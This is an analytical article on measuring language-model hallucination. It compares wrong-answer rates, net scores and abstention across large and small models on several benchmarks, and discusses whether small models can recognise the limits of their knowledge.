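On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave about as many wrong answers as Jais-3-3.7B, which can run on a phone or laptop. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more than twice as many, so counting only wrong answers would favor the small model.

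But GPT-5.6 Sol also gave more than four times as many right answers as Jais-3-3.7B on AA-Omniscience. About 72% of its answers were right, compared with 38% for the small model. With a penalty of *L* for each wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 70.5 − 27.8*L* and the small model scores 15.2 − 25.2*L*, so GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead until *L* reaches about 21. But the small model scores above zero only if *L* is below about 0.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol only if it is below about 2.5. Above 2.5, a model that never answered would score higher than both.

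Frontier models are no more consistent than small ones in how readily they abstain across tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly, but on none of the SimpleQA Verified questions. For Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, the rates were 83% and 3%. As with the small models, differences in the test instructions may explain part of this variation.

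### When models fail on different questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and these differ between models. A strong model answers most of the easier questions correctly, so its rate is measured on a smaller and harder set. Two models that behave identically when they lack a fact can therefore have different rates.

Suppose a test has 60 easier questions and 40 harder ones. A small model can correctly answer 10 of the easier questions, a large model can correctly answer 50, and neither can correctly answer any of the harder ones. Within each kind of question, the two models guess at the same rate when they lack the answer. For simplicity, assume that every guess is wrong.

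| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harder questions missed | 40 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate if both guess on 50% of the easier and 90% of the harder questions they miss | 68% | 82% |
| Hallucination rate if both guess on 90% of the easier and 50% of the harder questions they miss | 72% | 58% |

In the third row, the small model guesses on 25 easier questions and 36 harder ones, or 61 of the 90 it misses. The large model guesses on 5 easier questions and 36 harder ones, or 41 of the 50 it misses. The large model appears more prone to guessing only because harder questions make up more of its misses. In the last row, it appears less prone to guessing for the same reason.

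Either pattern could occur. Models might guess more on the harder questions if these ask for obscure details about famous subjects, such as the date a well-known singer's album was certified Gold, and less if they concern people and places whose names the models do not recognize. The objection therefore doesn't always favour the larger model, and adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for it.

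A fairer comparison uses only the questions that both models failed to answer correctly. If the large model's 50 failures in the example are all among the small model's 90, both models guess on 82% of those 50 in the first case and on 58% in the second. The comparison correctly shows no difference in behaviour. This method requires results for each question, which published tables rarely include.

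Even without those results, the totals limit how much of a real gap this effect could explain. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to answer 177 of the 600 AA-Omniscience questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 167 of them, for a hallucination rate of 94%. Jais-3-3.7B gave 151 wrong answers among its 509 failures, for a rate of 30%. If it also failed on all 177 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and all 151 of its wrong answers were on those questions, its rate there would be 151/177, or 85%. So in the most extreme case, the difference in questions could explain much of the gap, but not all of it. If its wrong answers were spread evenly across its failures, its rate on those 177 questions would still be about 30%, and the difference in questions would explain none of the gap.

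The two models' failures probably don't overlap completely, since the small model may answer a few questions correctly that GPT-5.6 Sol can't. Still, the calculation makes it likely that GPT-5.6 Sol guesses more readily. Guessing can be a good strategy under some scoring rules. If each of its answers had a 72% chance of being right, answering every question would be the best strategy for the net score, even though its hallucination rate would be 100%.

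Tests with invented concepts avoid the problem, because no model can have learned the answer and every model is given the same questions. But a model may respond differently to an invented concept than to a real bridge whose opening year it hasn't learned. For choosing between models, the wrong-answer rate and the net score are safer than the hallucination rate, since both cover all the questions.

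### Whether a small model can know its limits

OpenAI argues that smaller models can also avoid hallucinations, and that it may be easier for a small model to detect its limits. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

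A model that lacks knowledge does not have to give wrong answers, but calibration alone does not make it useful. A small model that knows one answer in ten could be perfectly calibrated by assigning 10% confidence to every answer, but any penalty that made it withhold its wrong answers would also make it withhold the right ones.

The Māori example is also easier than most real cases because the small model lacks a whole language. A small model's factual knowledge tends to have gaps throughout. It may know a bridge's name, city and designer but not its opening year. Its knowledge of the bridge is then partial, like that of the model in OpenAI's example that knows some Māori.

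Some small models have very low hallucination rates. On an earlier version of Jackson and colleagues' results page, MiniCPM5-1B (1%), G9v3-3B (12%) and G9v3-39A5B (13%) had the three lowest rates. The names suggest that the first two have about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At the launch in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, had a rate of 26%, compared with 48% for the company's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4.1 Opus.

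These rates show that small models can abstain, but not whether they abstain on the right questions. A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0%. Jais-3-0.9B has a rate of only 15%, but three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong. Larger Jais 3 models get a higher share of their answers right, which could reflect better judgment about when to answer, more knowledge or both.

Larger models do seem better at noticing that a question has no valid answer. On HalluScore, the Arabic test with many false premises, scores rose from 26% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 69% for the largest, and from 28% to 71% for Jais 3. Gemma 4's scores also rose with size. The test includes other questions too, so greater knowledge accounts for some of the rise.

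*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) separates two kinds of impossible request in programming. Some requests ask for something that theory rules out. Others involve something that sounds real but doesn't exist, such as an invented software package. The researchers measured how often models went along with each kind instead of pointing out the problem. For requests that theory rules out, the rate fell steadily with size:

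| Model size | Models | Hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 84% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% |

Size helped much less when the invented thing was plausible. Even the largest models made something up 85% of the time when a request involved a non-existent package for the programming languages JavaScript or Rust. The correlation between size and fabrication was weaker (−0.43, compared with −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities) and could be due to chance. The two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, which differ mainly in size, both had an overall fabrication rate of 46%.

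Larger models tend to reason better, which can help them recognize that a request is theoretically impossible. Reasoning does not reveal that a plausible package name is invented, because that requires information about which packages exist. Questions about obscure facts are more like the package example, so being better at spotting impossible requests may help little with them.

Other evidence suggests that size is not the deciding factor. AbstentionBench found almost no difference in average recall between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and the study of the Commit-Abstain Circuit found a usable signal in models with as few as 3 billion. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors are not reliably more consistent.

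A direct test of OpenAI's argument would be to train models of several sizes to abstain, using the same method, and then give each model a set of questions of which it can answer about half. All the models would then have about the same number of questions to answer and the same number to decline. If small models can detect their limits as well as large ones can, they should separate the two groups equally well.
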